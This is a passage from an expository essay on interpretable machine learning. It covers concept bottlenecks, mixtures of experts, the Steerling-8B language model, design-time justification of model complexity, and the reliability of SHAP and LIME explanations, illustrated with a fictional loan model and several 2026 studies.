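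A more flexible network can compute a new set of weights for each applicant and present the prediction as a weighted sum. This looks like a scorecard, but an opaque network sets the points. Ji and colleagues warn that without constraints such weights can pick up spurious correlations and become unstable. One remedy is the self-explaining neural network, which is trained to keep each weight close to how much the output changes when that input changes slightly.

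### Concept bottleneck models

A curve for each input is no help when the inputs are pixels or words, which mean little one by one. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues addressed this in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) by splitting the model into two stages:

$$x \xrightarrow{\;\phi\;} c \xrightarrow{\;\psi\;} y$$

The first stage, $\phi$, estimates a list $c$ of named concepts from the input $x$. The second stage, $\psi$, predicts the outcome $y$ from those concepts alone. For a knee X-ray, the concepts might include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and the outcome would be the severity of arthritis. Training requires examples labelled with both concepts and outcomes, and penalises errors in both. If the second stage is linear, a doctor can read it like a scorecard of medical findings.

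The doctor can also correct it. If the model puts the probability of a bone spur at 0.9 but the radiologist sees none, she can set the value to zero, and the second stage recalculates the severity. Koh and colleagues found that such corrections made the predictions more accurate, and that the uncorrected models were competitive with ordinary networks on X-rays and bird photographs. An auditor could also change a concept's value and check that the outcome moves as the model's weights imply. But the first stage remains opaque, so the auditor learns that a bone spur raised the severity but not why the model detected one. A concept's score may also carry information that its name does not cover, a fault called concept leakage.

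On some tasks the bottleneck makes predictions much worse. In *SHIFAMIND*, Sved and Lu (2026) used 113,918 hospital admissions to test models that read a discharge summary and assign standard diagnosis codes. A strict concept bottleneck, which had to predict 50 codes from 160 concepts such as fever and anticoagulation, reached a macro-F1 of 0.164, against 0.711 for LAAT, an ordinary network. Macro-F1 combines missed codes and false alarms into a score for each diagnosis, then averages those scores, and a perfect model gets 1. Sved and Lu used the same cut-off for every model, which can lower the F1 of a model whose probabilities run low, but the strict bottleneck also did far worse on AUC, which needs no cut-off (0.699 against 0.947).

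Their own design, SHIFAMIND, scored 0.712. For each concept, it gathers evidence from the summary as a list of 768 numbers. It averages these lists over all concepts, rescales the result and predicts the diagnoses from it. Clinicians see a simple score for each concept, but a separate part of the model computes those scores and the diagnosis does not depend on them, so a doctor who corrects the score for "fever" does not change the diagnosis. SHIFAMIND therefore recovers the lost accuracy by giving up what made the bottleneck useful to an auditor, which is that the displayed concepts determine the diagnosis.

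### Gated experts

A mixture of experts combines several smaller models, and a gate decides how much each one counts for a given case. In most such systems the experts are interchangeable neural networks. Chatterjee, Dey and Bose (2026), in *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning*, use experts of different and simpler kinds:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{e} g_j(x)\,p_j(y \mid x), \qquad g_j(x) = \frac{\exp(x^\top\theta_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{e}\exp(x^\top\theta_k)}$$

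$p_j$ is the probability from expert $j$, and $g_j$ is the gate's weight for that expert. The weights are positive and add up to one. Each depends on a weighted sum of the inputs, with coefficients $\theta_j$, so people can inspect the gate as well. An expert can be a shallow decision tree, a linear support vector machine or a quadratic discriminant analysis model. The support vector machine separates the classes with a straight boundary. Quadratic discriminant analysis describes each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points and draws a curved boundary between the clouds.

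For the refused applicant, the tree might estimate a risk of 12% with a weight of 0.7, the linear expert 8% with a weight of 0.2, and the quadratic expert 10% with a weight of 0.1. The weighted sum is 11%. Because the tree has the largest weight, the auditor turns to it, where she can follow the applicant's path through its yes-or-no tests.

Training alternates between three steps:

1. For each past loan, calculate how much of the credit each expert deserves. If the gate weighted two experts equally and the borrower defaulted, an expert that had predicted 30% gets three times the credit of one that had predicted 10%.
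2. Refit each expert, counting a loan more heavily the more credit the expert got for it.
3. Adjust the gate so that its weights move towards these shares of credit.

The experts gradually specialise in different kinds of borrower. Chatterjee and colleagues report accuracy competitive with random forests (large ensembles of decision trees) and with a mixture made only of trees, on artificial and real datasets. The argument for combining trees with linear experts is that a tree needs many splits to approximate a sloping line, which a linear expert can represent with a single equation.

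*When Explanation Is Architecture* (2026), a blog post by the builder of a system that recommends financial products, describes gate weights in practice. Its claims rest on the builder's word. The company's earlier system returned a ranked list of products with no explanation. The team planned to add SHAP to the new one but dropped the idea for three reasons. SHAP's attributions can vary with the background data, the sample size and the random seed, and the team wanted to give a supervisor the same answer fifteen months after a prediction. Running SHAP on every prediction would have multiplied serving costs several-fold. And if SHAP's explanation differed from what the model did, the regulator would see only the explanation.

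The team instead built a model with seven experts, each with its own mathematical structure and a name that staff can translate into business terms. For example, a 35% weight on the "temporal" expert appears as "recent spending pattern" in the reason the customer receives. The system logs the weights with every prediction.

When supervisors heard that the "causal" expert had a weight of 38%, they asked which of its inputs had driven the conclusion. The gate weights could not show this, so the team added a component that scores individual inputs. Its first version ranked the inputs in much the same order for every customer, and the team had to change the component's training target before the scores varied from person to person. Another component flags customers who look unlike those in the training data, so that the system can tone down or withhold its stated reason.

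The builder admits three limits. People still have to judge whether a given weight makes business sense. When all seven weights are nearly equal, the explanation is accurate but useless, because it shows only that everything contributed a little. And if the company replaces the seven experts with a single network, the team loses the built-in explanation and has to go back to post-hoc methods.

The builder's argument about computation is stronger than the one about stability. The model produces gate weights with each prediction, without extra computation. But they are still available fifteen months later because the system logged them, and a bank could log SHAP values too. The weights also measure only how much the model relied on each expert. They don't show whether the "causal" expert captures cause and effect, and researchers have long disputed whether the similar attention weights inside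 language models explain anything.

### A language model with named concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs applied the concept bottleneck at a much larger scale in August 2026. Their language model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens (words or word fragments). For any passage the model generates, a user can see which words in the prompt influenced it, which concepts contributed to it, and which training texts resemble it. The resemblance does not prove that those texts caused the output, and the researchers do not claim that it does.

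The team prepared the concepts before training. One language model tagged 44 million short passages, and the team merged about 500 million tags into 33,732 named concepts, which include topics and features of style such as tone. A smaller model then labelled the training texts. To test whether the concepts meant anything to people, the team gave annotators only lists of words typical of a concept. In 55% of responses, annotators judged that the words formed a recognisable concept. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, annotators rated the machine-generated names 3.98 out of 5 on average, and names written by other annotators 3.50.

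Steerling's concept module sits between the main network and the output layer, which gives every possible token a score. The module splits the score into three parts:

$$s_y = w_y \cdot v_{\text{named}} + w_y \cdot v_{\text{unnamed}} + w_y \cdot v_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $s_y$ is the score of token $y$, and $w_y$ contains the output layer's weights for it. The vector $v_{\text{named}}$ is the sum of the named concepts, each multiplied by how active it is. $v_{\text{unnamed}}$ is the same sum for 101,196 further concepts that the model learned without labels. The residual, $v_{\text{rest}}$, is whatever neither group captures. The split is exact because the output layer only multiplies and adds. During training, penalties push the named concepts to match their labels, the unnamed ones to reconstruct what is left, and the two groups to carry different information. In the finished model, at most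 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts can contribute to a score, so a user has up to 160 entries to read.

Steerling's training task also helps explain its outputs. Most language models learn to predict the next token, but Steerling learns to restore hidden ones, so its training inputs contain many blanks. A user can therefore measure a prompt word's influence by replacing it with a blank and comparing the outputs, which avoids the unrealistic combinations of inputs that SHAP can create.

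To measure how the module affects performance, the team trained conventional next-token models and models that restore hidden tokens, each with and without the module. For each of these four families, they trained four to six sizes of model at each of four fixed amounts of computation, then compared the lowest loss each family reached. Loss is higher when a model gives the correct token a lower probability. The fitted curves imply that ten times the computation cuts the loss of the conventional models by about 13% without the module and 15% with it. For the models that restore hidden tokens, the figures are about 11% and 15%.

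Madsen, Ismail and colleagues conclude that interpretability adds "a small, fixed" offset, which does not grow with scale. They express it through the slopes of these curves, not as an amount of added loss. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* calls it a "fixed tax". The concept library is the same size in every model, so it takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest and about 4% in Steerling. The researchers think this burden makes the smallest models look worse than they should and so exaggerates the improvement with scale. The steeper slopes therefore do not mean that concepts help larger models learn.

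The results show no sign of a growing penalty, but they come from small models. The paper describes the range as three orders of magnitude, but the budgets in the fits differ by a factor of about 50, and Steerling used roughly 250 times the largest of them. The team used the small models to predict a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. That gap of 0.11 is the forecast's error, not the penalty from the module. Measuring the penalty at full size would require training an otherwise identical model without the module on the same data.

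The team compared Steerling with other developers' models. On seven benchmarks it averaged 51.6%, against 57.8% for six open models of similar size, mostly from 2023 and 2024. It beat LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek 7B and lost to the other four. All six used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, so the gap combines the effect of the module with the effect of less computation. After further training to follow instructions, Steerling fell further behind, averaging 33.6% on a partly different set of six benchmarks, against 45.4% for five comparable models.

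A small loss in performance may also mean that the constraint has little effect. Diederich (2025), in *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs*, trained GPT-2, a small language model, to keep its attention within meaningful groups of words. The version with the smallest increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, raised it by only 4.0%. But that version scored 0.19 for keeping attention within the groups, compared with 0.12 for a model with no constraint. A strict version scored 0.51 and raised perplexity by 22.4%.

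In Steerling, concepts account for 88% of the total size of the contributions to a score, and the residual accounts for the rest. In the team's small models, all four measures of interpretability, including this share, improved with size. But the 88% includes both named and unnamed concepts, and three-quarters of the concepts had no name in training. An auditor who needs reasons in words would need the share for named concepts alone.

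Users can also strengthen or weaken a concept, much as the radiologist corrects a bone spur. This worked poorly at first because the model's training had not included such changes. After the team added them to the training, the average score for how clearly the chosen concept appeared in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. The score for writing quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06, still well below the 1.59 that the earlier version achieved when the user described the concept in the prompt instead.

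A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without those concepts affecting its decisions. The formula partly answers this objection, since each concept's contribution is a term in the sum that produces the score. But it does not guarantee that a concept's name describes everything the concept encodes, or explain how the main network, which holds most of the 8 billion parameters, determines which concepts to activate. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues say they do not claim to make the entire model understandable.

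They also tried removing the residual from a version with about 1.5 billion parameters, so that everything had to pass through the concepts. This necessarily raised the concepts' share to 100%, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, fell from about 36% to 31%, and the team kept the residual.

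## The case for justifying the design before the model is used

Steerling's developers can tell an auditor why the model has a residual, because they trained a smaller version without one and measured what it lost. That evidence comes from a model the team built and rejected, so nobody could get it by studying the finished Steerling. Likewise, the bank can show the auditor why it chose a tree ensemble only if it has comparisons it made before the choice.

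The European Central Bank (ECB, 2025) revised its guide to the internal models that banks use to calculate their capital requirements, and clarified how banks may use machine learning in them. According to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025), the guide aims to ensure that the performance of these models justifies their complexity. Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* notes that a later update kept this expectation. To meet it, a bank has to know how well a simpler model would have performed.

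For the fictional loan model, a useful record would contain:

- **Assumptions.** Estimated risk must never fall as missed payments rise. Years in the current job may raise or lower it.
- **Alternatives.** The bank tried a scorecard, an ensemble of 50 trees and one of 400, and tuned each with the same effort.
- **A test that could overturn the choice.** If the 50-tree model loses less than a stated amount of accuracy, the bank will use it.
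- **Results.** The file includes every run, with dates, whether or not it favoured the final model.

Without a test that could have gone against the larger ensemble, the file would only describe the bank's preference.

### Declaring an assumption and testing it

The bank can do more than write down its assumption about missed payments. Common software for tree ensembles can enforce it during training:

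1. The bank marks each input as +1 if risk may only rise with it, −1 if risk may only fall, or leaves it unmarked.
2. While growing a tree, the software considers splits such as "three or more missed payments". It rejects any split that would give the side with more missed payments a lower risk.
3. It limits the values further down each branch, so that later splits cannot reverse the order.
4. No single tree then lowers the risk as missed payments rise, so their sum cannot do so either, provided the other inputs stay the same.

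Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much such constraints reduce accuracy on five public credit datasets, using three software libraries. The main measure was AUC, here the probability that a random defaulter gets a higher risk estimate than a random borrower who repaid. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. On the largest dataset, with about a million loans, the constraints reduced AUC by an average of 0.1% of its value. The largest reduction was 2.4%, on a dataset of about 10,500 records of Polish companies, where Koklev constrained 41 of the 64 inputs. The mean squared error of the predicted probabilities for those companies also rose by about 13%.

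Koklev then reversed the signs, so that the models had to treat, for example, a better credit score as riskier. If the original signs were right, this should reduce AUC much more. The average loss of AUC rose from 0.9% to 8.6%, and on one dataset from 0.2% to 21.2%. But for the Polish companies, the reversed signs reduced AUC only about 1.6 times as much as the original ones. Koklev suggests reconsidering any constraints that reduce AUC about as much as their reversed versions do, and by that standard the constraints for the Polish companies should be reconsidered.

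The test has two weaknesses for an audit. It reverses all the signs at once, so one mistake among the 41 could go unnoticed. It also depends on the data, so if the data omit the relatives' guarantees from the earlier example, the result will count against a correct constraint. Koklev therefore starts from economic reasoning and earlier research, checks the signs on training data only, and leaves inputs such as age unconstrained when their effect is unclear.

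Nobody can declare that a brighter pixel in an image always means higher risk. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, use a softer constraint. People mark the region that should matter, and during training an attribution method looks for the regions that best support the model's prediction. Training penalises the model if the most important of these regions lies outside the marked area. Chen and colleagues treat the marks as incomplete guidance and do not take agreement with them as proof that the model relies on the right evidence.

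### Comparing with a smaller model on equal terms

A comparison with a smaller model is fair only if both models get the same tuning. If the bank tries 600 combinations of settings for the large ensemble and uses the defaults for the small one, the difference in AUC is partly due to the extra tuning. Koklev avoided this by searching the same grid for the constrained and unconstrained models, with 625 combinations for four datasets and 256 for the largest.

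Tuning a model's training settings can improve it more than changing its architecture. In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, Wijaya (2026) had an AI agent improve small language models in runs of about 100 experiments. In some runs the agent could change both the architecture and the training settings, and in others only the settings. On English text, changes to the architecture produced 81% of the improvement. On SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as strings of characters, the agent did better when it could change only the settings. A team that had only run the search that allowed both kinds of change on molecules would probably have credited the new architecture with the gain. The models had about 8.6 million parameters and were trained for five minutes each, so the percentages may not hold for larger models.

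The bank also has to decide how much accuracy it would give up for a simpler model. Suppose the 50-tree model's AUC is 0.003 lower than the 400-tree model's, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.006 to 0.000. The interval shows which differences are compatible with the data. If $L$ and $U$ are its lower and upper ends and $m$ is the loss the bank will tolerate, the rule is:

$$\text{pass if } L > -m, \qquad \text{fail if } U < -m, \qquad \text{otherwise inconclusive}$$

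If the tolerated loss is 0.010, the smaller model passes, because the largest plausible loss is 0.006. If the tolerated loss is 0.005, the result is inconclusive, because the true loss could be above the limit, at 0.006, or below it, at 0.002.

A developer who sets the tolerated loss after seeing the interval can therefore choose the verdict. The bank should set it beforehand, ideally based on how much a given loss of AUC would cost in bad loans. It should also decide beforehand what to do if the result is inconclusive, such as collecting more test data. Four times as many test loans would roughly halve the width of the interval. If the estimate stayed at −0.003, the new interval would run from about −0.0045 to −0.0015, and the smaller model would then pass at 0.005 as well.

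That outcome would be a pass even though the smaller model is almost certainly a little worse. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), a study of a robot controller, reports two such results. Removing or replacing parts of the system lowered performance by a few percentage points at most, but for two of the changes the interval excluded zero. The paper describes their effect as "no more than a few points, in a consistent direction" rather than "no effect".

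### Too little capacity or too little data

If both models perform poorly, the bank needs to know whether to buy more data or change the model. A learning curve can help. It plots a model's score against the number of examples used in training:

1. Set aside a fixed group of loans for testing.
2. Draw random samples of different sizes from the remaining loans.
3. Train the same kind of model on each sample, repeat with new draws, and average the scores.
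4. Plot the scores on the training loans and the test loans.

Repetition matters because a sample of 1,000 loans with a 5% default rate contains only about 50 defaults. *Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2026), which applies this procedure to motion-sensor data, uses ten sample sizes and several draws at each. Its tolerances for deciding when a curve has stabilised were also fixed before data collection. The bank might get these invented results:

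| Training loans | Weighted sum: training AUC | Weighted sum: test AUC | Neural network: training AUC | Neural network: test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| 2,000 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 4,000 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.71 |

The weighted sum scores about the same on both groups and has stopped improving, so more loans will not help it. The neural network fits its training loans almost perfectly but does much worse on the test loans. It has too much capacity for 4,000 loans, though its test score is still rising. The usual explanation divides a model's expected squared error into three parts:

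$$\text{expected error} = \text{noise} + \text{variance} + \text{bias}^2$$

Noise is the part of the outcome that the inputs cannot predict. Variance is how much the model's predictions would change with a different training sample, and it tends to shrink with more data. Bias is the error caused by the model being too simple, and more data do not remove it.

A flat curve can mean either that the weighted sum is too simple or that the data are noisy, so the bank has to try a more flexible model to find out which. If an ensemble reaches 0.75 on the test loans, the weighted sum lacked capacity. If every model stops at 0.72, the bank probably needs better inputs.

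*Machine Learning* (2025) notes that very large neural networks can fit their training data exactly and still predict new cases accurately, so a near-perfect training score does not prove that a model is too large. Learning curves can also be irregular. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of these curves, documents cases in which the error falls, rises to a peak and falls again as the training set grows. A bank that measured the error at only two sample sizes could mistake the rise for evidence against collecting more data.

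### Removing a component

Developers often justify a component with an ablation, in which they remove it and measure how much worse the model performs. They can delete it from the trained model or train a new model without it, and the results can differ greatly. Suppose the bank replaces every applicant's years in the current job with the average, and the ensemble's AUC falls by 0.020. When the bank retrains without that input, AUC falls by only 0.002, because the new model gets most of the same information from age and income. Retraining is the relevant test for a design file, which has to justify the bank's need for the input, because deletion only measures how much the existing model depends on it.

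Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, found a similar gap in networks that label each position in a long genetic sequence. Some blocks in these networks are designed to let the model use information from more distant positions. Deleting the blocks from a trained network gave an estimate of their contribution 8.3 times as large as retraining without them did on simulated genomes, and 16.1 times as large on real ones. The blocks also contained normalisation layers, which rescale values using averages over the whole sequence and so pass on information about distant positions. Deleting the blocks removed these layers too, whereas a network trained without the blocks got the information through its remaining normalisation layers.

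Deletion can also make a component look less important than it is. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes "self-repair" in language models, in which later parts of the network compensate for a missing one. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) warns that a deletion can push a model into internal states that never occur in normal use, so a failure may reveal little about the part removed.

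### An audit of an ultrasound classifier

In *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (August 2026), Song, Sun and colleagues used most of these methods on a single system, which sorts ultrasound images into ten classes. The most complex version, Full-EDL, adds several components to a standard image network. One weights regions of the image, a router picks two of four experts for each image, and a gate shifts between the experts and a shared fallback path depending on how uncertain the model is. "EDL" stands for evidential deep learning, a training objective that makes the model estimate how much evidence it has for each class. Versions marked "CE" use cross-entropy, the usual objective.

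To test the gate, Song and colleagues took three trained copies of Full-EDL and forced each to use only the experts, then only the fallback. The predicted class differed for only 1.0% of images, so the gate's choice rarely affected the prediction. The gate might still have helped the other parts learn during training, so they also trained a model, Expert-only-EDL, without the gate, the fallback, the region weighting and the part that estimates uncertainty for the gate.

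Another version, Simple-CE, replaces all the added components with one ordinary block. Song and colleagues made that block wide enough to give the model 2.411 million parameters, close to Full-EDL's 2.438 million, so that a smaller model size could not explain a worse score. They trained each version ten times with the same set of random seeds, kept every run, and compared the results with Full-EDL's using 90% intervals.

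They tolerated a loss of 0.01 in macro-F1, the class-averaged score used earlier for diagnosis codes, and applied the pass, fail or inconclusive rule. They also tolerated an increase of 0.02 in calibrated loss, which penalises a model for giving the correct class a low probability. Before measuring it, they rescaled every model's probabilities on separate images. Finally, they checked how well each model's confidence separated familiar images from scans of a kind it had never seen. They vetoed a version if the interval included a drop of 0.03 or more in AUC on this test. The main dataset, with 4,403 images, gave these averages:

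| Version | Parameters (millions) | Macro-F1 | Calibrated loss | AUC for unfamiliar (fetal) scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-EDL | 2.438 | 0.790 | 0.427 | 0.960 |
| Full-CE | 2.438 | 0.789 (inconclusive) | 0.373 (pass) | 0.948 (no veto) |
| Expert-only-EDL | 2.121 | 0.785 (inconclusive) | 0.432 (pass) | 0.961 (no veto) |
| Simple-CE | 2.411 | 0.783 (inconclusive) | 0.376 (pass) | 0.936 (veto) |
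| Slim-CE | 1.229 | 0.789 (inconclusive) | 0.368 (pass) | 0.940 (veto) |

The added components did not reliably improve macro-F1, but the audit did not show that any simpler version was good enough on that measure either. For Expert-only-EDL, for example, the interval ran from −0.0145 to +0.0036. On a second dataset of 16,520 images, Simple-CE scored higher than Full-EDL (0.923 against 0.912), but the result was again inconclusive. Simple-CE passed on calibrated loss and narrowly avoided the veto, with the interval for unfamiliar lung scans reaching −0.0295. Song and colleagues chose Simple-CE for images like those in training, but did not claim that it could safely replace Full-EDL on unfamiliar ones.

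Simple-CE's lower calibrated loss compared with Full-EDL is weak evidence for simplicity, because the two models differ in both structure and training objective. Full-CE keeps every component and has almost the same loss as Simple-CE, so the improvement seems to come from the objective. Slim-CE is better evidence about the effect of size, because it has half the parameters of Full-CE and nearly the same scores.

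Song and colleagues had no patient identifiers, so images of the same patient may appear in both training and test data. Their intervals cover only variation between training runs, so a new group of patients could give different results. They describe the margins as prespecified, but say only that they fixed the decision rules before examining results on the second dataset. An auditor would want dated proof that they did this for both datasets.

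### Making the record part of the program

A design file can be accurate when someone writes it and wrong after the next software update. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Dynamics Graph World Model*, propose a stricter arrangement, a "structural contract" that the program itself executes. They work on world models, which predict how a system will change step by step. Their systems are graphs, such as river gauges connected by channels. The developers declare how each gauge's flow changes on its own and how water travels between gauges. A learned correction can then adjust the result by a limited amount:

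$$F = \alpha_S f_S + \alpha_N f_N + \alpha_R B_\varepsilon(f_R), \qquad B_\varepsilon(z) = \varepsilon\tanh(z/\varepsilon)$$

$F$ determines the change at each step. The declared mechanisms are $f_S$ for a single gauge and $f_N$ for the connections. $f_R$ is the learned correction, and the $\alpha$ terms are weights. The function $B_\varepsilon$ keeps the correction between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, however large the network's output is. A final projection step moves any forbidden result, such as a negative flow, to an allowed value. Training can adjust some parameters within declared limits but must not change others. An expert must approve any new channel or rule change.

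A credit version could fix the main effects and limit the learned correction to 0.2 on the log-odds scale. If the declared part put the refused applicant at 11%, the correction could move her only to between about 9.2% and 13.1%. That whole range is above the bank's 8% limit, so the auditor would know that the refusal did not depend on the learned part.

The contract does not guarantee better predictions. Wang and colleagues tested it on five gauges in the Potomac basin, forecasting 90 minutes ahead. In a calm month, their model's average error was 29.3 cubic feet per second, compared with 22.8 for predicting no change. Over a longer period with extreme floods, their model's error was 108, compared with 892 for predicting no change and more than 2,200 for every neural network. The learned correction improved the river forecasts but roughly doubled the error on a water-pipe network, where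 the declared mechanisms were already nearly correct.

Wang and colleagues also admit that the method cannot be used to audit an unconstrained network and projection cannot reveal a rule nobody declared. They call their research questions "pre-registered", but explain that they froze the criteria themselves and did not file them with a third party.

### Objections

A design file does not explain individual decisions, so it cannot satisfy the refused applicant's right to an explanation. A declared constraint does let the bank assure her that one fewer missed payment, with everything else unchanged, would not have raised her estimate. But the bank needs another method to tell her how much her missed payments mattered.

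The developer also writes the record, and has an interest in making the chosen model look good. A bank could run twenty comparisons and file only the three that favoured the ensemble, or give the scorecard a poor set of inputs. Dated test plans and complete logs make this harder, particularly if someone outside the development team holds the plan. The better safeguard is to keep the data and code so that the bank's validators can repeat the comparison, add a rival model that the developers left out, and see whether the result holds. They could not do this with only a written rationale for the model's conceptual soundness. Even after repeating the tests, the validators need evidence from outside the dataset to settle whether an assumption about borrowers is true.

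A bank that buys a vendor's model usually cannot create the record afterwards, because it lacks the training data needed to retrain the model with a component removed. It can still train a scorecard on its own past loans and compare the scorecard's estimates with the vendor's on later loans. If the bank sets a tolerated loss in advance and makes this comparison before signing the contract, it has design-time evidence for its own decision to buy. It will still not know why the vendor built the model that way unless it makes disclosure of those reasons a condition of the purchase.

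## Do the explanations match what the model computes?

A record of why a bank built or bought a model contains little about what the trained model computes. For that, the bank needs a post-hoc or an architectural explanation, and supporters of the two disagree most sharply about faithfulness. Rudin argued that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, but this does not establish how often. The error is difficult to measure because there is no known correct explanation of a black box to compare against. Researchers can instead test a post-hoc method on a glass-box model, whose computation they can read, and check whether the method's explanations match it.

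### A test with a known answer

In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on a model that screens people for past heart attacks, using data from 442,067 people who answered an American health survey in 2022. The model was an explainable boosting machine, an additive model built from small decision trees, so the researchers could calculate exactly how much each input mattered overall. They then applied Kernel SHAP and LIME to it as if it were a black box and compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the true ranking.

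One of their measures, Kendall's tau, compares two rankings pair by pair:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Identical rankings have a tau of 1. Suppose the true ranking is missed payments, debt, income, and an explanation puts debt ahead of missed payments. Two of the three pairs are still in the right order, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. On the heart model, the methods scored as follows (the last column assumes that no inputs tie):

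| Method | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, 25 samples | 0.724 | 14% |
| Kernel SHAP, 500 samples | 0.870 | 7% |
| LIME, where it levelled off | about 0.63 | 19% |

More samples brought Kernel SHAP closer to the truth but did not help LIME.

Their other measure, Jaccard overlap, is the number of inputs that two lists share, divided by the number of different inputs in the two lists together. LIME's ten strongest inputs had an overlap of 0.45 with the true ten. Two lists of ten that share six inputs contain 14 different ones, and 6/14 is 0.43, so LIME found about six of the ten. Bin Tareaf and colleagues write that it misidentified "roughly half", but their figure implies that it misidentified about four of the ten.

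The test was hard on both LIME and SHAP. LIME is designed to explain single cases, not to rank inputs across a population. The researchers also coded categories such as smoking status as whole numbers when they ran LIME, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Some terms in the glass-box model depended on two inputs, and SHAP divides the effect of such a term between them. Even exact Shapley values might therefore not have reproduced the model's own ranking perfectly.

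In the same study, the researchers also trained XGBoost, an ensemble of trees, and explained it with TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models. The resulting ranking had a tau of 0.884 with the glass-box model's importances and got no closer even with 10,000 samples. The remaining disagreement does not show that TreeSHAP misdescribed XGBoost, because the two models may have relied on the inputs to different degrees even though they were about equally accurate.

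### Exact values and sampling error

A bank that uses SHAP can often avoid sampling error. For tree ensembles, TreeSHAP calculates the values from the structure of the trees, without sampling groups of inputs. The computation grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the square of the trees' depth (Xiang, Shi and colleagues, *RoSHAP*, 2026). Other types of model may also allow an exact answer, because Kernel SHAP gives the exact Shapley values if it evaluates every group of inputs (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026). With fourteen inputs, a bank could run all 16,384 groups for a disputed refusal. No sampling uncertainty then remains, as *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026) points out.

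If the bank does sample, it can measure the error and report it. *Shapley Values* (2025) compared a formula for the error of sampled Kernel SHAP values with the actual spread over repeated runs. In its example, the formula was already accurate at 256 samples. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so four times as many samples halve it. The bank might report that missed payments added 3.0 percentage points to an applicant's estimate and debt added 2.8, each give or take 0.4. Those figures would not justify telling her that missed payments were the main reason.

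Without such margins, a ranked list of reasons can look more certain than it is. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes an applicant in a German credit dataset whom a neural network confidently classed as a bad risk. Repeated runs of the same explanation procedure put different inputs at the top of her list. The paper also warns that measures based on the size of the scores can suggest stability even when the top-ranked inputs change. A bank that sends customers their top reasons should therefore test whether those reasons and their order stay the same across repeated runs.

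Exact values still depend on how the bank fills in the inputs it treats as unknown. Suppose a model ignores income. It estimates a risk of 15% for people with high debt and 5% for everyone else, and half of all applicants have high debt, so the average is 10%. Among people on low incomes, 80% have high debt. The bank wants to explain the 15% estimate of an applicant with a low income and high debt:

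- **Averaging over people with her income.** Knowing her income raises the expected estimate from 10% to 13%, because it makes high debt more likely. SHAP gives income 1.5 of the 5 percentage points and debt 3.5.
- **Filling in debt from all applicants, whatever their income.** Knowing her income changes nothing. SHAP gives debt all 5 points.

Both answers are exact, but an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses income needs the calculation that fills in debt with values from all applicants. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that Kernel SHAP fills in unknown inputs this way by default. The other calculation attributes an effect to income that income does not have in the model.

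### Retraining can change a correct explanation

An explanation can also change because the model has changed. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared SHAP rankings across training runs with different random seeds. The top five inputs had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.80 for boosted trees and 0.76 for a random forest, but only 0.38 for a neural network. Between different types of model, the average overlap was 0.44, or about three shared inputs out of five, although their accuracies differed by less than four percentage points. Correlations between the full rankings were much higher, at 0.83 to 0.98, because most of the 47 inputs barely mattered in any of the models.

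In an example from Xiang and colleagues, three models trained on different splits of a cancer dataset all classified their test cases perfectly, but SHAP gave a different top three genes for each. They propose resampling the data, retraining the model many times and reporting how the scores vary. They tested this on artificial data with 1,000 inputs, ten of them informative. When they applied SHAP to a single trained model, the most informative input scored practically zero, but ten retrainings were enough to rank it second.

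That zero was the right score if the single model made no use of the input, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the input has nothing to do with cancer. The bank's auditor also has to separate what a model uses from what predicts the outcome. To explain last January's refusal, the bank needs the scores of the model it used in January, because an average over a hundred retrained models would not describe the model that made the decision. But if the bank wants to claim that missed payments are the strongest predictor of default, one model's scores are weak evidence, even if they are exact.

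### What one explanation reveals about other applicants

An auditor may learn very little even from an exact, stable explanation. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) examines what a person can safely conclude from a local explanation about how the model treats other cases. The paper defines "informative" by elimination. Suppose the auditor knows only that the bank's model is some kind of decision tree and that it gave the refused applicant an estimate of 11%.

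1. She lists every tree that would give this applicant 11%.
2. The bank shows her the explanation, and she crosses out every tree that would have received a different one.
3. She draws a random group of other applicants and compares the predictions that the full list could produce for them with those that the shortened list could produce.

In symbols, with $f$ as the bank's model, $x_0$ as the applicant, $\mathcal{F}$ as the set of models the auditor considers possible and $\mathcal{E}$ as the explanation method, the two lists are:

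$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

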